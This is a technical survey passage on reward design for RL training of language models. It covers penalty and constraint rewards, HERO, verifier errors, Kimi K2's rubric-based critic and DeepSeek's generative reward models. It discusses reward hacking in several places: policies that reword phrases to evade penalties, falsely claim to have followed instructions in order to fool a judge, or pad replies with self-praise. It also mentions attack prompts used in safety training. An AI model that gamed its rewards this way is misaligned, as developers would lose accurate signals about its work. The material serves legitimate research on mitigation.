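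A reward of zero is a severe penalty only if it is the lowest possible reward. On a scale like MiniMax's, where a response that loses to the reference scores −1, a reply that cites an invented study would get 0 and score higher than an honest but weak reply.

Other penalties subtract from the reward and leave room for a trade. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, trained models on multiple-choice medical questions with

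reward = w_b · correct − w_a · P_answer − w_s · P_structure

The first penalty applies when the reasoning section just states an answer, and the second when the model writes too much before that section. The reported results are better-formatted reasoning and less reward hacking, with good accuracy. But a correct answer with no reasoning still earns some reward if w_a is small compared with w_b. The first penalty also depends on similarity to a list of phrases such as "the answer is definitely", so a policy might avoid it by rewording.

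The size of a penalty can have an unexpected effect when training compares rollouts within a group. Rombach and colleagues scored invalid diagrams either −1 or 0. For example, a group might contain three valid diagrams that score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and one invalid diagram.

| Reward for the invalid diagram | Advantages of the valid diagrams | Advantage of the invalid one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.88, +0.56, +0.24 | −1.69 |
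| −1 | +0.71, +0.57, +0.44 | −1.72 |

The harsher penalty mostly shrinks the differences among the valid diagrams and barely increases the push against the invalid one. This may help explain why the penalty did more for Qwen than discourage invalid output. Rombach and colleagues found that it made Qwen less likely to settle on one template but had no measurable effect for Llama.

### Constraints

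A constraint sets a minimum for one quality while training maximizes another. A developer might require 80% of answers to be correct and maximize the preference score within that limit. A policy that answers 85% correctly could then give up five percentage points of correctness for better style. Because the minimum applies to the average, individual wrong answers can still earn high rewards.

Researchers at Meta used judges as constraints in *The Perfect Blend* (2024). A preference model scored the responses, and a mixture of rule-based and language-model judges checked whether each response broke a requirement for its task. Because the judges check each response separately, they work more like gates than like a minimum average score. Research on constraining averages has continued, for example in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*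 (2026), which maximizes a weighted sum of some preference objectives while keeping average scores on others above set thresholds.

Training usually enforces such a limit through a multiplier that changes as it goes. In *CAPO* (2026), one model rewrites the instructions for an agent, and the score for a rewrite is

pass rate − λ₁ · (excess tool use − limit₁) − λ₂ · (requests to a human − limit₂)

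The two multipliers start at 1, change according to how far the agent is from each limit, and stay between 0 and 10. *CAPO* also describes a comparison method that trains the agent itself with GRPO and keeps the multipliers fixed. λ times the limit is then the same for every rollout in a group, so it drops out of the advantage. A constraint with a fixed multiplier is therefore a weighted sum in which the limit has no effect.

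Changing the multiplier during training does give the limit an effect, but not immediately. Suppose a developer adds λ · (v − limit) to the preference scores of responses A to D. At λ = 1, the advantages are the same as with the plain sum, and B ranks first. B's advantage becomes negative only when λ passes 3.95, and by then many updates may have pushed the policy toward answers like B.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, constrained methods also lost substantial correctness. This is evidence against relying on limits on averages, though it may not apply to judges that check every response.

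### HERO: ranking within the correct and incorrect groups

Tao and colleagues' method, HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), uses a learned score mainly to break ties. A verifier first divides a prompt's rollouts into correct and incorrect. Within each of these two groups, HERO rescales the learned scores to a narrow range, which the paper calls *stratified normalization*:

incorrect: −α + 2α · q
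correct: 1 − β + 2β · q

with q = (s − min) / (max − min + ε)

Here s is the rollout's learned score, min and max are the lowest and highest learned scores among the rollouts with the same verdict, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. α and β set the widths of the two ranges. As long as α + β is below 1, no learned score can lift a rejected answer above an accepted one.

With α = β = 0.1, wrong answers get rewards between −0.1 and 0.1, and correct ones get rewards between 0.9 and 1.1. Responses A to D get 1.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.9, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1.18, −0.78, −1.18 and +0.78. B ranks above C, but training makes both less likely.

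When all the rollouts in a group have the same verdict, a verifier alone provides no training signal, but HERO still ranks them. This is one of its main attractions. However, GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so even a narrow range of rewards produces full-sized advantages. If all four responses had been wrong, their advantages would have been +0.46, +1.35, −1.31 and −0.49, the same as if the learned score were the only reward. Choosing a small α therefore limits the learned score's influence only in groups with both right and wrong responses.

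HERO also gives each prompt a weight based on σ_u, the standard deviation of its rollouts' learned scores:

w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) / (1 + exp(−k · (σ_u − σ̄)))

where σ̄ is a running average of σ_u, w_min is 0.5, w_max is 2.0 and k is 5. (The paper's appendix gives 0.4, 3.0 and 6 instead.) A prompt with an average spread gets a weight of 1.25. The aim is to spend more of the training on prompts where the responses differ.

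The paper multiplies the rewards by this weight, which would have no effect under standard GRPO because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. The weight can matter only if the training code applies it to the advantages or skips the division. Tao and colleagues do call the step advantage reweighting, and they report that it raised scores from 60.8 to 62.0 on tests with easily checked answers and from 69.4 to 73.2 on a harder one.

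### What HERO's experiments found

Tao and colleagues took their training problems from OpenMathReasoning, a public collection. They built three sets of 2,000 problems: one with answers that a rule could check, one with answers that it had trouble checking, and one with 1,000 of each. To sort the problems, they generated a solution to each and ran the rule-based checker on it. Problems whose solutions failed went into the hard-to-verify pool, so some of them may have been hard to solve rather than hard to verify.

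They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base after a short round of supervised fine-tuning on the models' own correct answers. The main baselines each used only one of HERO's two reward sources, either the learned score from AceMath-7B-RM or the rule-based verifier. Four of the six tests had easily checked answers. On the other two, GPT-4o (GPT-4.1 for OctoThinker) compared the models' answers with the answer key. The table gives the averages.

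| Training problems | Reward | Qwen3: easy to verify | Qwen3: hard to verify | OctoThinker: easy to verify | OctoThinker: hard to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | – | 48.2 | 47.1 | 33.3 | 27.0 |
| Easy to verify | Learned score | 56.4 | 54.6 | 38.1 | 28.7 |
| | Verifier | 58.3 | 57.1 | 37.6 | 30.3 |
| | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 | 40.1 | 32.6 |
| Hard to verify | Learned score | 55.1 | 53.7 | 35.4 | 30.9 |
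| | Verifier | 47.4 | 54.2 | 34.6 | 27.8 |
| | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 | 41.0 | 34.6 |
| Mixed | Learned score | 55.1 | 54.0 | 35.6 | 30.1 |
| | Verifier | 56.1 | 58.9 | 35.4 | 28.2 |
| | HERO | 58.8 | 64.1 | 40.2 | 33.2 |

HERO had the highest average in all 12 comparisons. Its largest lead came from training Qwen3 on easily checked problems and testing it on problems that are not easily checked. HERO scored 66.3 there, compared with 54.6 for the learned score alone and 57.1 for the verifier alone.

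Plain weighted sums did much worse than HERO. With weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the verifier, the trained model scored 57.6, 58.7 and 55.9 on the easily checked tests, compared with HERO's 62.0. On hard-to-verify problems, the sums scored 60.2, 61.4 and 60.4, and HERO scored 73.2. HERO's 73.2 comes from HardVerify-Math, one of the two hard tests, where the verifier alone scored 61.0. That is a lead of about 30 of the test's 250 problems. Adding the learned score in a weighted sum brought almost no benefit over the verifier alone.

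Most of the gain came from ranking the rejected answers. When Tao and colleagues graded only those and gave every accepted answer the same reward, the scores were 61.4 on the easily checked tests and 68.4 on the hard ones. Using a learned model ten times larger (72 billion parameters) made little difference.

These results cover only mathematics and two small models. They also provide little evidence about style, because AceMath-7B-RM learned from problems with checkable answers, so its score is largely another estimate of whether a solution is right. In one batch of rollouts, it usually ranked correct answers above wrong ones and was close to guessing in only 13.7% of groups. A preference model trained on conversations may not be as useful for ranking wrong answers to a mathematics problem.

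### When the verifier is wrong

The case for gating depends on the verifier being right when it disagrees with the learned score. Under a looser rule from *BaseReward*, an answer that exactly matches the key earns 1, and any other answer earns σ(s), the learned score squashed to between 0 and 1. The table shows the advantages that four rules give to responses A to D. The gate also uses σ(s) as its style score, with w = 1.

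| Rule | A (accepted) | B (rejected) | C (rejected) | D (accepted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | +0.76 | +0.96 | −1.57 | −0.15 |
| Gate | +1.12 | −1.00 | −1.00 | +0.87 |
| HERO | +1.18 | −0.78 | −1.18 | +0.78 |
| BaseReward's rule | +0.62 | +0.50 | −1.73 | +0.62 |

If the verifier is right, the gate and HERO do best. If B is correct but the verifier rejected it because of its format, the gate and HERO make a correct answer less likely, while the other two rules reinforce it. If the verifier accepted D by mistake, only the plain sum makes D less likely. A gate therefore relies on the verifier being right, which can be a poor assumption on hard-to-check problems. Even the best rule-based verifier that Tao and colleagues tested on such problems rejected almost a third of the correct answers, and about a quarter of its rejections were mistakes.

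Tao and colleagues' training results show this drawback. On hard-to-verify tests, HERO's lead over the verifier alone shrank from 9.2 points to 2.3 when the training problems were also hard to verify. On easily checked tests, it still led the verifier by 9.4 points but beat the learned score alone by only 1.7. One would expect these results if the verifier rejected every rollout in many groups, so that only the learned score ranked them. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that an unreliable verifier biases the division of rollouts into correct and incorrect.

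BaseReward's rule tolerates false rejections much better, because B still earns 0.97, almost as much as an exact match. However, a wrong answer can also earn 0.97, and style makes no difference among answers that match. In tests with a 3-billion-parameter model that reads images, the combined reward came first or tied for first on eight of nine measures. It scored 64.3 on MathVista, a mathematics test, compared with 63.1 for the rule alone and 60.9 for the learned score alone. On LLaVA-Wild, a conversation test, the figures were 85.0, 80.3 and 84.0. An exact match is a very strict test for answers in ordinary language, so there were many good answers for a more forgiving rule to recover.

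Relying more on the learned score is also risky. When Tao and colleagues trained on hard-to-verify problems with that score alone, the average score rose from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH500, a standard mathematics test, fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and to almost zero by step 150. The scores in the table above must come from an earlier point in training. HERO depends on the same learned score whenever the verifier rejects a whole group.

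A developer can also improve the verifier and keep the gate strict. Tao and colleagues tried Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a judge of whether the answer matched the key, with no learned score. Trained with this judge on easily checked problems, the model scored 62.5 on the hard-to-verify tests, compared with 57.1 for the rule and 66.3 for HERO. With mixed training problems, it scored 63.3, less than a point behind HERO. StepFun also uses a language model to verify answers. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* says that the verifier first checks each prompt four times, and StepFun keeps only the prompts on which all four checks agree. This removes prompts on which the verifier is inconsistent, but not those on which it makes the same mistake every time.

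## Kimi K2: a model that judges its own answers against rubrics

Gates and tie-breaking rules need a verifier, but the request for advice about leaving a job has none. When training Kimi K2, released in July 2025, Moonshot AI had the model rank its own responses to such requests against written rubrics. It also kept training the model as a judge, using tasks where the right verdict was already known. The technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), presents these two steps as a way to extend RL from checkable tasks to subjective ones.

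### The gym of checkable tasks

Most of the general RL stage still ran on tasks that Moonshot calls verifiable. Moonshot collected these tasks in a "gym", a common name for a set of training environments with a shared interface.

| Task | Source of the prompts | What scores the response |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science and logic | Expert-written questions, Moonshot's own extraction, open datasets, and puzzles such as Sudoku and Morse code | A checkable answer |
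| Competition programming | Open and synthetic problems | Tests, including human-written ones found in the pretraining data |
| Software engineering | Issues and pull requests from GitHub | Unit tests run in a sandbox |
| Instruction following | Expert-written prompts, automatic augmentation, and a model trained to write difficult instructions | Code, a language-model judge and a check for false claims |
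| Faithfulness to the context | Not stated | A judge trained to examine single sentences |
| Safety | Hand-written prompts that an attack model turns into attempts to get around safeguards | A judge with a rubric for the task, which returns success or failure |

For mathematics, science and logic, Moonshot kept only problems of moderate difficulty, measured by how often the fine-tuned model solved them within a set number of attempts. This avoids many groups in which all rollouts pass or all fail.

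The last three rows rely at least partly on language models, so Moonshot uses "verifiable" more broadly than this report uses "verifier". The difference matters because Moonshot also uses rollouts from verifiable tasks to train its judge.

Moonshot added a separate layer to detect responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction, because such claims can mislead a language model acting as judge. For example, if the policy writes "Here is your poem in exactly 14 lines" above a poem of 15 lines, a line counter will still count 15, but a language model may accept the claim. This is especially likely when the constraint is hard to measure, such as keeping a consistent tone.

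The faithfulness judge checks for sentences that make a factual claim the context doesn't support. In the refund task, the context would include the shop's rules and the results of the order lookup. If the policy wrote that refunds take three days and nothing in the context gave a time, the judge should flag that sentence. Checking one sentence at a time makes an invented detail easier to catch in a mostly accurate reply. But a policy could also satisfy this judge by making very few claims, so the reward also needs a judge that scores usefulness.

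### Ranking the policy's own responses

K2 judges its own responses on creative writing, open-ended questions and other subjective tasks. Moonshot calls it a critic in this role, but unlike the critic in PPO, it reads responses and decides which is better.

1. During supervised fine-tuning, Moonshot trains K2 on a mixture of open and in-house preference data. This gives the model some skill as a judge before RL starts.
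2. During RL, the policy writes several responses to a prompt.
3. The critic compares the responses in pairs, using a set of rubrics, and ranks them.
4. The policy learns from these results through the same objective that it uses for mathematics, which subtracts the mean reward for the prompt.
5. Meanwhile, rollouts on the gym's tasks keep updating the critic.

*Kimi K2* does not give the formula that turns a ranking into a reward. One simple option is to reward each response with the share of its comparisons that it wins. Four harbor poems need six comparisons, and if the results are consistent, the poems get 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Subtracting the mean leaves +0.50, +0.17, −0.17 and −0.50. These values are on roughly the same scale as the +0.5 and −0.5 from a mathematics problem with two right answers and two wrong ones. Larger groups take much more compute, though, since 16 responses need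 120 comparisons.

Liu and colleagues found that side-by-side comparison suits language-model judges. K2 also compares the policy's responses with each other, so the standard rises as the policy improves, whereas a policy could surpass MiniMax's fixed reference answer.

The drawback is that a ranking doesn't measure absolute quality. If all four poems are dull, the least dull one still gets +0.50. If the poems are nearly identical, the critic still has to rank them, and win shares would turn that ranking into rewards as large as if the poems differed clearly.

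### What the rubrics ask for

The critic uses three types of rubric. Core rubrics express the values that Moonshot wants its assistant to have in every conversation, and prescriptive rubrics are meant to stop reward hacking. Moonshot's data team writes the third type for particular kinds of instruction. An appendix to *Kimi K2* includes the core and prescriptive rubrics, but none of the data team's.

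| Rubric | Type | What it asks of a response |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity and Relevance | Core | Address everything the user wants in few words. Avoid long lists unless the task needs them. If the user wants a choice, give one clear answer. |
| Conversational Fluency and Engagement | Core | Keep the conversation natural and coherent, offer relevant observations, ask follow-up questions sparingly and suit the tone to the situation. |
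| Objective and Grounded Interaction | Core | Deal with the substance of the request. Don't comment on the question or the conversation, and don't flatter the user. |
| Initial Praise | Prescriptive | Don't begin by complimenting the user or the question, for example with "Good question!" |
| Explicit Justification | Prescriptive | Don't include any sentence or clause that explains why the response is good or how it met the request. |

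The core rubrics require a lot of judgment, and they can conflict. Someone deciding whether to leave a job to care for a parent might get a short reply with a clear recommendation, or a longer one that acknowledges how hard the decision is and asks about savings. The clarity rubric favors the short reply, and the engagement rubric probably favors the longer one. Moonshot publishes no weights for resolving such conflicts.

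The prescriptive rubrics are much narrower. The ban on opening compliments partly repeats the core rubric against flattery, which suggests that the broad wording wasn't enough to stop the critic from rewarding such compliments. The ban on justification targets sentences such as "This poem uses concrete images to capture the loneliness of the harbor." Such a sentence adds little for a reader but could persuade a judge that the images are concrete. The rubric allows a response to describe its own content, so the critic has to distinguish description from self-promotion.

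Moonshot can mark some rubrics as mandatory. Even so, the critic may weigh them against its "internal priors", meaning the preferences it already has from earlier training. This gives it room to be sensible when a rubric doesn't fit, for example when a user asks for a compliment. It also makes the reward harder to inspect. With a weighted checklist, a developer can see which criteria a response failed and how many points it lost for each. K2's critic can let a response win for reasons that nobody wrote down, and a response that breaks a mandatory rule could still win. (Moonshot also acknowledges that these rubrics may favor overconfident answers.)

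Before RL began, Moonshot had already used rubrics to select the supervised fine-tuning data that taught K2 to use tools. It collected more than 3,000 real tools and generated over 20,000 synthetic ones, then created agents and tasks to go with them. Each task had its own rubric listing what counted as success, how the agent should use its tools and what to check along the way. Language models played the users, and a simulator returned the results of tool calls. A judge then kept only the trajectories that met the rubric's criteria. Rubrics used this way can reject every attempt at a task, whereas a ranking always puts one attempt first.

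### Token budgets, selected data and temperature

Moonshot added three things to its RL objective to keep results improving across so many kinds of task.

The first is a token budget, a maximum response length that depends on the type of task. RL often makes responses longer, and outside reasoning tasks the extra length rarely helps enough to justify the extra compute. The training code cuts off any response that exceeds the budget and applies a penalty. This also limits how much the policy can raise its scores from the critic simply by writing more.

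Moonshot also trained K2 on hand-selected, high-quality examples throughout RL, using an auxiliary loss called PTX. This loss is meant to keep the model from forgetting useful skills or overfitting to the RL tasks. Ouyang and colleagues used a similar loss for InstructGPT, with pretraining text as the data. The PTX loss may partly substitute for a KL penalty. K2's objective limits how far the policy moves from the version that sampled the responses, but that version is replaced as training goes on, so many small steps can add up to a large change. The selected examples, by contrast, stay the same.

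The third addition is a schedule for temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. Training on creative writing and complex reasoning starts with a high temperature, so that the policy tries varied approaches, and then lowers it to make the output more reliable. A high temperature also helps the critic, because four different poems are easier to rank than four versions of the same one. Late in training the poems will be more alike, so more of the critic's choices may be close to arbitrary.

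Moonshot says the budgets made responses more concise and the selected data substantially improved generalization, but gives no figures for either effect.

### Does training on checkable tasks keep the critic sound?

A fixed judge becomes less reliable as the policy changes, because the policy starts to write responses unlike any that the judge learned from. Moonshot argues that K2's critic avoids this problem. Its argument has three premises and a conclusion:

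- **Learning:** Rollouts on checkable prompts come with objective verdicts, so training on them improves the critic.
- **Transfer:** A critic that has improved on checkable tasks also becomes better at judging subjective ones.
- **Keeping pace:** The rollouts come from the current policy, so the critic adjusts its standards as the policy changes.
- **Conclusion:** The reward for subjective tasks therefore stays sound throughout training.

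The critic can plausibly learn from verifiable tasks. If one rollout solves a mathematics problem and another fails, the right ranking is known, and training can correct the critic when it prefers the wrong rollout. But when every rollout passes or every one fails, the verdicts provide no ranking to learn from. And if Moonshot uses rollouts from all its verifiable tasks, some of the verdicts come from other judges, so the critic may learn their mistakes too.

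The weakest premise is that the critic's judgment transfers from verifiable tasks to subjective ones. It probably does for some parts of a subjective task. A critic trained on the faithfulness tasks may detect a made-up statistic in a reply about caring for a parent, and one trained on instruction following may detect that a reply ignores half the question. But no task in the gym tests whether an image in a poem is fresh or whether advice is kind. Training on correctness could even make the critic overrate poems that are orderly and explicit, as good solutions to problems are.

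The claim that the critic keeps pace with the policy depends on transfer from checkable tasks to subjective ones. Suppose the critic gives higher scores to poems that end with a lighthouse going dark, and the policy learns to end every poem that way. Recent mathematics rollouts give the critic evidence of how the policy now does mathematics, but not that the ending has become a cliché. The critic can therefore be up to date on checkable tasks and still reward the trick in poems. Moonshot's use of prescriptive rubrics suggests that it didn't rely on the loop alone to prevent this.

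*Kimi K2* tests none of the three premises directly. Its account of RL and its evaluation results include no ablation of the loop, such as a run with a frozen critic, and don't show how often the critic agreed with people at the start and end of training. Moonshot did run controlled comparisons for pretraining. In one, training once on each of ten rephrased versions of a text, instead of ten times on the original, raised accuracy on a factual test from 23.76% to 28.94%.

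The finished model did very well on subjective tasks. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where language models judge the answers, its win rate was 85.0%, compared with 68.5% for Claude Opus 4 and 59.3% for DeepSeek-V3. People also rated it highly. It ranked fifth overall, and first among open models, on a public leaderboard based on more than 3,000 user votes. But K2 also differed from its competitors in size, pretraining data and fine-tuning, so we can't tell from these results how much the critic contributed.

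The faithfulness results have a similar problem. K2 scored 88.5 on FACTS Grounding, 20 points above DeepSeek-V3, but Moonshot had based its faithfulness judge on that benchmark's evaluation method, so a good score is to be expected. On FaithJudge, another test of whether answers stick to their sources, K2 scored 92.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 93.2.

A direct test would be to start two runs from the same checkpoint, update the critic in only one, and have people compare the resulting poems and advice without knowing which run produced them.

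### Evidence from small agents that write their own rubrics

*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the learning premise some outside support. It describes training a 4-billion-parameter model that splits a task into subtasks and delegates them to copies of itself. A program can check the final result, but the agent creates the subtasks as it goes, so they often have no reference answer.

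Before delegating a subtask, the agent writes a rubric for it, with weights that add up to 1. It can't change the rubric once the copy starts work. Afterwards the same model scores the result as

s = g · Σ w_j c_j

where g is 1 if the copy completed the subtask and 0 if not, w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is a score between 0 and 1 for that criterion. This score becomes the reward for the subtask.

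Training the agent to write better rubrics needs an outside source of truth. If the final task reward trained both the rubrics and the work, the agent could learn to write rubrics that give high scores to whatever it already does. Lyu and colleagues instead run the same subtask several times from the same starting point and get a pass-or-fail verdict on each attempt. For every pair in which attempt i passed and attempt j failed, the loss is

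max(0, δ − s_i + s_j)

where δ is the margin by which a pass should outscore a fail. With δ = 0.2, a rubric that gives 0.7 to the pass and 0.6 to the fail has a loss of 0.1. If it gives them the scores the other way round, the loss is 0.3. The method skips groups in which all the attempts had the same outcome.

They tested the agent in two text-based environments. TextCraft-Synth is a crafting game in which a program can check every subtask. TextWorld-Sync requires several agents to coordinate, and a language model judges the subtasks. The table shows the average share of tasks solved, over three random seeds. It leaves out variants with an extra reward for splitting tasks well.

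| Reward for each subtask | Agent trained to write rubrics? | TextCraft-Synth | TextWorld-Sync |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside pass-or-fail verdict | No | 68.93% | 51.93% |
| Outside pass-or-fail verdict | Yes | 72.47% | 45.62% |
| The agent's own rubric score | No | 72.26% | 51.10% |
| The agent's own rubric score | Yes | 74.84% | 60.26% |

When rubric scores were the reward, training the agent to write rubrics raised success by 2.6 points in one environment and 9.2 in the other. The smaller gain is less certain because the trained agent's results had a standard deviation of 1.4 points across seeds. Most of the larger gain came from hard tasks, where success rose from 15% to 46%.

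Lyu and colleagues conclude that learning to judge subtasks makes the agent better at solving them. The second row of the table only partly supports this. When the agent learned to write rubrics but the reward still came from an outside verdict, success rose on TextCraft-Synth and fell by 6 points on TextWorld-Sync. Using the improved rubrics as the reward gave a more reliable benefit.

For K2, this is evidence that verified outcomes can make a model's judgments of its own work more useful in training. It is weak evidence about transfer, because the agent's rubrics were trained on attempts at subtasks in an environment and then used to score more subtasks in the same environment, and none of these tasks was a matter of taste. The training also differs, since Lyu and colleagues trained the agent to write rubrics, whereas Moonshot trains a critic to apply rubrics that come from outside the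 loop.

Two other comparisons on TextCraft-Synth bear on K2's design. Without rubric training, the success rate was 72.26% when a new rubric was written for each subtask and 67.77% when one general rubric was reused for every subtask. K2's core rubrics are also general, so K2 may depend heavily on the human-written rubrics for particular instructions. In the other comparison, success fell from 74.84% to 65.77% when the agent was also rewarded for rubrics that spread the scores of different attempts far apart. Widely spread scores don't help if they rank the attempts in the wrong order, and they can create differences between attempts that failed equally. A critic that has to rank four nearly identical poems also risks creating differences that aren't there.

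Lyu and colleagues point out another weakness of fixed rubrics, which is that they saturate as the policy improves. Once no response begins with a compliment, for example, a rubric against compliments no longer distinguishes between responses. Several methods from 2026 therefore train the model that writes the rubrics along with the policy. One of them, EvoRubrics, trains the two as adversaries. Most of these methods keep the rubric writer separate from the policy, but Lyu and colleagues use one set of weights for both.

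### What changed in K2.5 and K3

Moonshot's next major report, *Kimi K2.5* (February 2026), describes a version of the model that also reads images and video. K2.5 still uses rules for checkable tasks but gives learned judgment a much wider role. K2's critic handled subjective requests, while K2.5's generative reward models also assess the work of coding agents, search agents and agents that make things such as documents and web pages, in addition to the verified rewards for those tasks. They assess qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and visual appearance. For example, a test suite can confirm that a web page works, and a reward model can then assess whether it looks good.

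Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics, suited to different contexts, to make reward hacking harder. A trick that works on one rubric may fail on another, though a weakness shared by all the reward models would remain. Moonshot describes the reward models as an extension of K2's self-critique, but does not repeat the argument that checkable rollouts keep subjective judgments sound. It also does not compare K2.5's results with and without them.

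Many of the rules for images give partial credit. When the policy marks an object in a picture, its reward depends on how much its box overlaps with the correct one. When it counts objects, the reward depends on how far off the count is. RL on visual tasks also improved results on text. Scores rose from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and from 84.3% to 86.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Training on one kind of checkable task can therefore help with another, but these results don't show whether it can also improve a model's judgment of poems.

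Moonshot found a problem with the token budgets, too. Models trained under strict limits often failed to make use of more tokens when they later had them, and cut their reasoning short on hard problems. Its remedy, called Toggle, switches between two phases every m iterations. In one phase, the reward is

r · 1[ average accuracy < λ or length ≤ budget ]

where the bracket is 1 if either condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the other phase, the reward is just r, with no limit except the maximum length. The budget for each problem is a chosen percentile of the lengths of its correct responses, which Moonshot measures once at the start.

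For example, suppose λ is 0.6 and three of four rollouts are correct, but one of the correct ones is over budget. The average accuracy is 0.75, so the budget applies and the long answer earns 0, the same as the wrong one. In the next phase it earns 1 again. If only one rollout had been correct, the average would have been 0.25 and the correct answer would have earned 1 at any length. Li and colleagues found that a reward for brevity does the most damage on problems that the policy rarely solves, and Toggle doesn't apply the budget to those problems. In a test on K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2, Toggle cut output by 25% to 30% with almost no loss in performance. This is much better evidence than Moonshot gave for K2's original budgets.

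K2.5 can also split a task among several agents working in parallel, and Moonshot trains the agent that coordinates them with

λ₁ · (creating subagents) + λ₂ · (subtasks finished) + (success on the whole task)

Moonshot rewards the coordinator for creating subagents because it otherwise tends to default to a single agent. That reward alone would encourage the coordinator to create many subagents with nothing useful to do, so Moonshot also rewards finished subtasks. The weights on both rewards fall to zero during training, leaving only the reward for success on the whole task. The easier rewards can therefore help the policy early in training without determining what it finally learns to do.

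*Kimi K3* (July 2026) describes a 2.8-trillion-parameter model trained with RL across general, agentic and coding domains at several levels of reasoning effort. According to Diogenes's study notes on the technical report, also titled *Kimi K3*, Moonshot replaced the single joint training run with RL on nine experts, one for each combination of domain and effort level. It then combined the experts through on-policy distillation, in which a single student model learns to match their token probabilities on text the student writes.

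## Reward models that write principles and critiques before scoring

Kimi K2's critic ranks responses using rubrics written in advance. Other generative reward models write their own criteria for each prompt, critique the responses against those criteria, and then score them. DeepSeek published such a model in April 2025. By 2026, DeepSeek had stopped using conventional preference models and was training its policy to act as the judge.

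### What the model writes for one prompt

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, introduced DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter judge trained from Google's Gemma 2. It reads a prompt and one or more responses, then writes *principles*, which are weighted criteria suited to the prompt. Next it writes a *critique* that assesses the responses against those principles, and finally it gives each response a score from 1 to 10.

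Suppose the policy has written four replies to the person who wants advice on leaving a job to care for a parent. The judge's output might look like this:

| Part | What the judge writes |
|---|---|
| Principles | Covers money and alternatives to resigning (40%). Acknowledges how hard the decision is (30%). Suggests a concrete next step (30%). |
| Critique | Reply 1 is warm but recommends resigning without mentioning savings or leave. Reply 2 suggests asking about unpaid leave and working out how long the savings would last, though its tone is stiff. Reply 3 mentions leave but no next step. Reply 4 gives general facts about caregiving and ignores the decision. |
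| Scores | 5, 8, 6, 5 |

GRPO turns these scores into advantages of −0.82, +1.63, 0 and −0.82. The judge reads all four replies together, so it can compare them, but it still gives each one its own score. Showing the judge a list of responses instead of one pair at a time changed its accuracy by at most half a point.

The weights only guide the judge model, which writes the overall score itself. No program calculates the score by multiplying the weights by marks for each principle, so a developer can read why Reply 2 won but can't recalculate its score of 8.

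Asking an ordinary model to write principles first did little to improve its judgments. On a set of hard conversation comparisons, GPT-4o chose the better response 76.1% of the time without principles and 75.9% with its own. When Liu and colleagues kept only the principles that had led to correct verdicts, its accuracy rose to 77.8%. The filter used the correct answers to the test questions, so selection explains part of the gain. Still, the result suggested that it was worth training models to write good principles.

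### Self-principled critique tuning

DeepSeek's training method, self-principled critique tuning, has two phases.

The first is *rejective fine-tuning*. An existing model, DeepSeek-V2.5, judged each set of responses three times, and DeepSeek discarded every judgment whose scores disagreed with the known preference. It also dropped items on which all three judgments were right, since those were too easy. The model rarely judged some hard items correctly, so DeepSeek also sampled judgments with the best response given as a hint. This worked less well because, with the hint, the model sometimes cut its critique short, especially on reasoning problems. The fine-tuning data contained 186,000 judgments that passed these filters and about 1.07 million general instruction examples.

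The second phase is RL with GRPO. For each prompt, the judge writes four sets of principles, critiques and scores, and a program gives each set a reward:

+1 if the response that people preferred has the highest score, with no tie
−1 otherwise

Judging thus becomes a task with a verifier, even when the prompt asks for a poem, because a program can check the scores against the label without assessing the poems itself. The principles and critique affect the reward only through the scores they lead to.

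DeepSeek gave no reward for correct formatting and relied on a fairly strong KL penalty instead. Of the four values it tried, from 0 to 0.08, the highest was the most stable. With weak penalties, the judge's accuracy collapsed on some tests, such as those for ordinary chat or harmlessness. The two phases took about 35 hours on 128 A100 GPUs.

### Several judgments and a vote

A single judgment can miss something important, so DeepSeek-GRM samples several, each with its own principles and critiques, and adds up their scores. It also shuffles the responses before each judgment so that their order matters less.

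One of the published examples compares two JavaScript functions for calculating a number sequence, one correct and one that adds an extra term. The last column comes from a *meta reward model*, a separate model that outputs a single number estimating whether a judgment is right.

| Judgment | Correct function | Faulty function | Meta reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 8 | −15.8 |
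| Second | 9 | 5 | 1.3 |
| Third | 10 | 7 | 1.7 |
| Total | 27 | 20 | |

In the first judgment, correctness carried 40% of the weight and both functions were marked wrong, yet both scored 8. The vote still favors the correct function because the other two judgments reflect the difference. With the meta reward model, DeepSeek normally adds up scores from only the better-rated half of the judgments.

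Voting also makes ties rarer, because eight marks from 1 to 10 can add up to anything from 8 to 80.

DeepSeek-GRM's average accuracy across four benchmarks rose from 67.9% with one sampled judgment to 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32. Part of this gain only makes up for the randomness of sampling, since a single judgment scored 69.9% when the model always chose its most likely next token. The meta reward model raised accuracy further, to 72.0% with eight judgments and 72.8% with 32.

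The benefit of voting over several judgments depends on the task. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), voting over six judgments raised accuracy on reasoning comparisons from 84.3% to 89.2%, but accuracy on ordinary chat stayed at 96.9%.

### How good DeepSeek-GRM was in 2025

DeepSeek trained several other kinds of reward model from the same Gemma model on compatible data, so the comparison is fair. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the average covers four benchmarks. PPE Correctness uses pairs in which one response is verifiably right, and RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness.

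| Reward model | Average | PPE Correctness | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model with Bradley-Terry loss | 68.6 | 66.7 | 57.9 |
| Generative judge that only picks a winner | 67.8 | 58.8 | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM after fine-tuning only | 68.8 | 59.6 | 67.0 |
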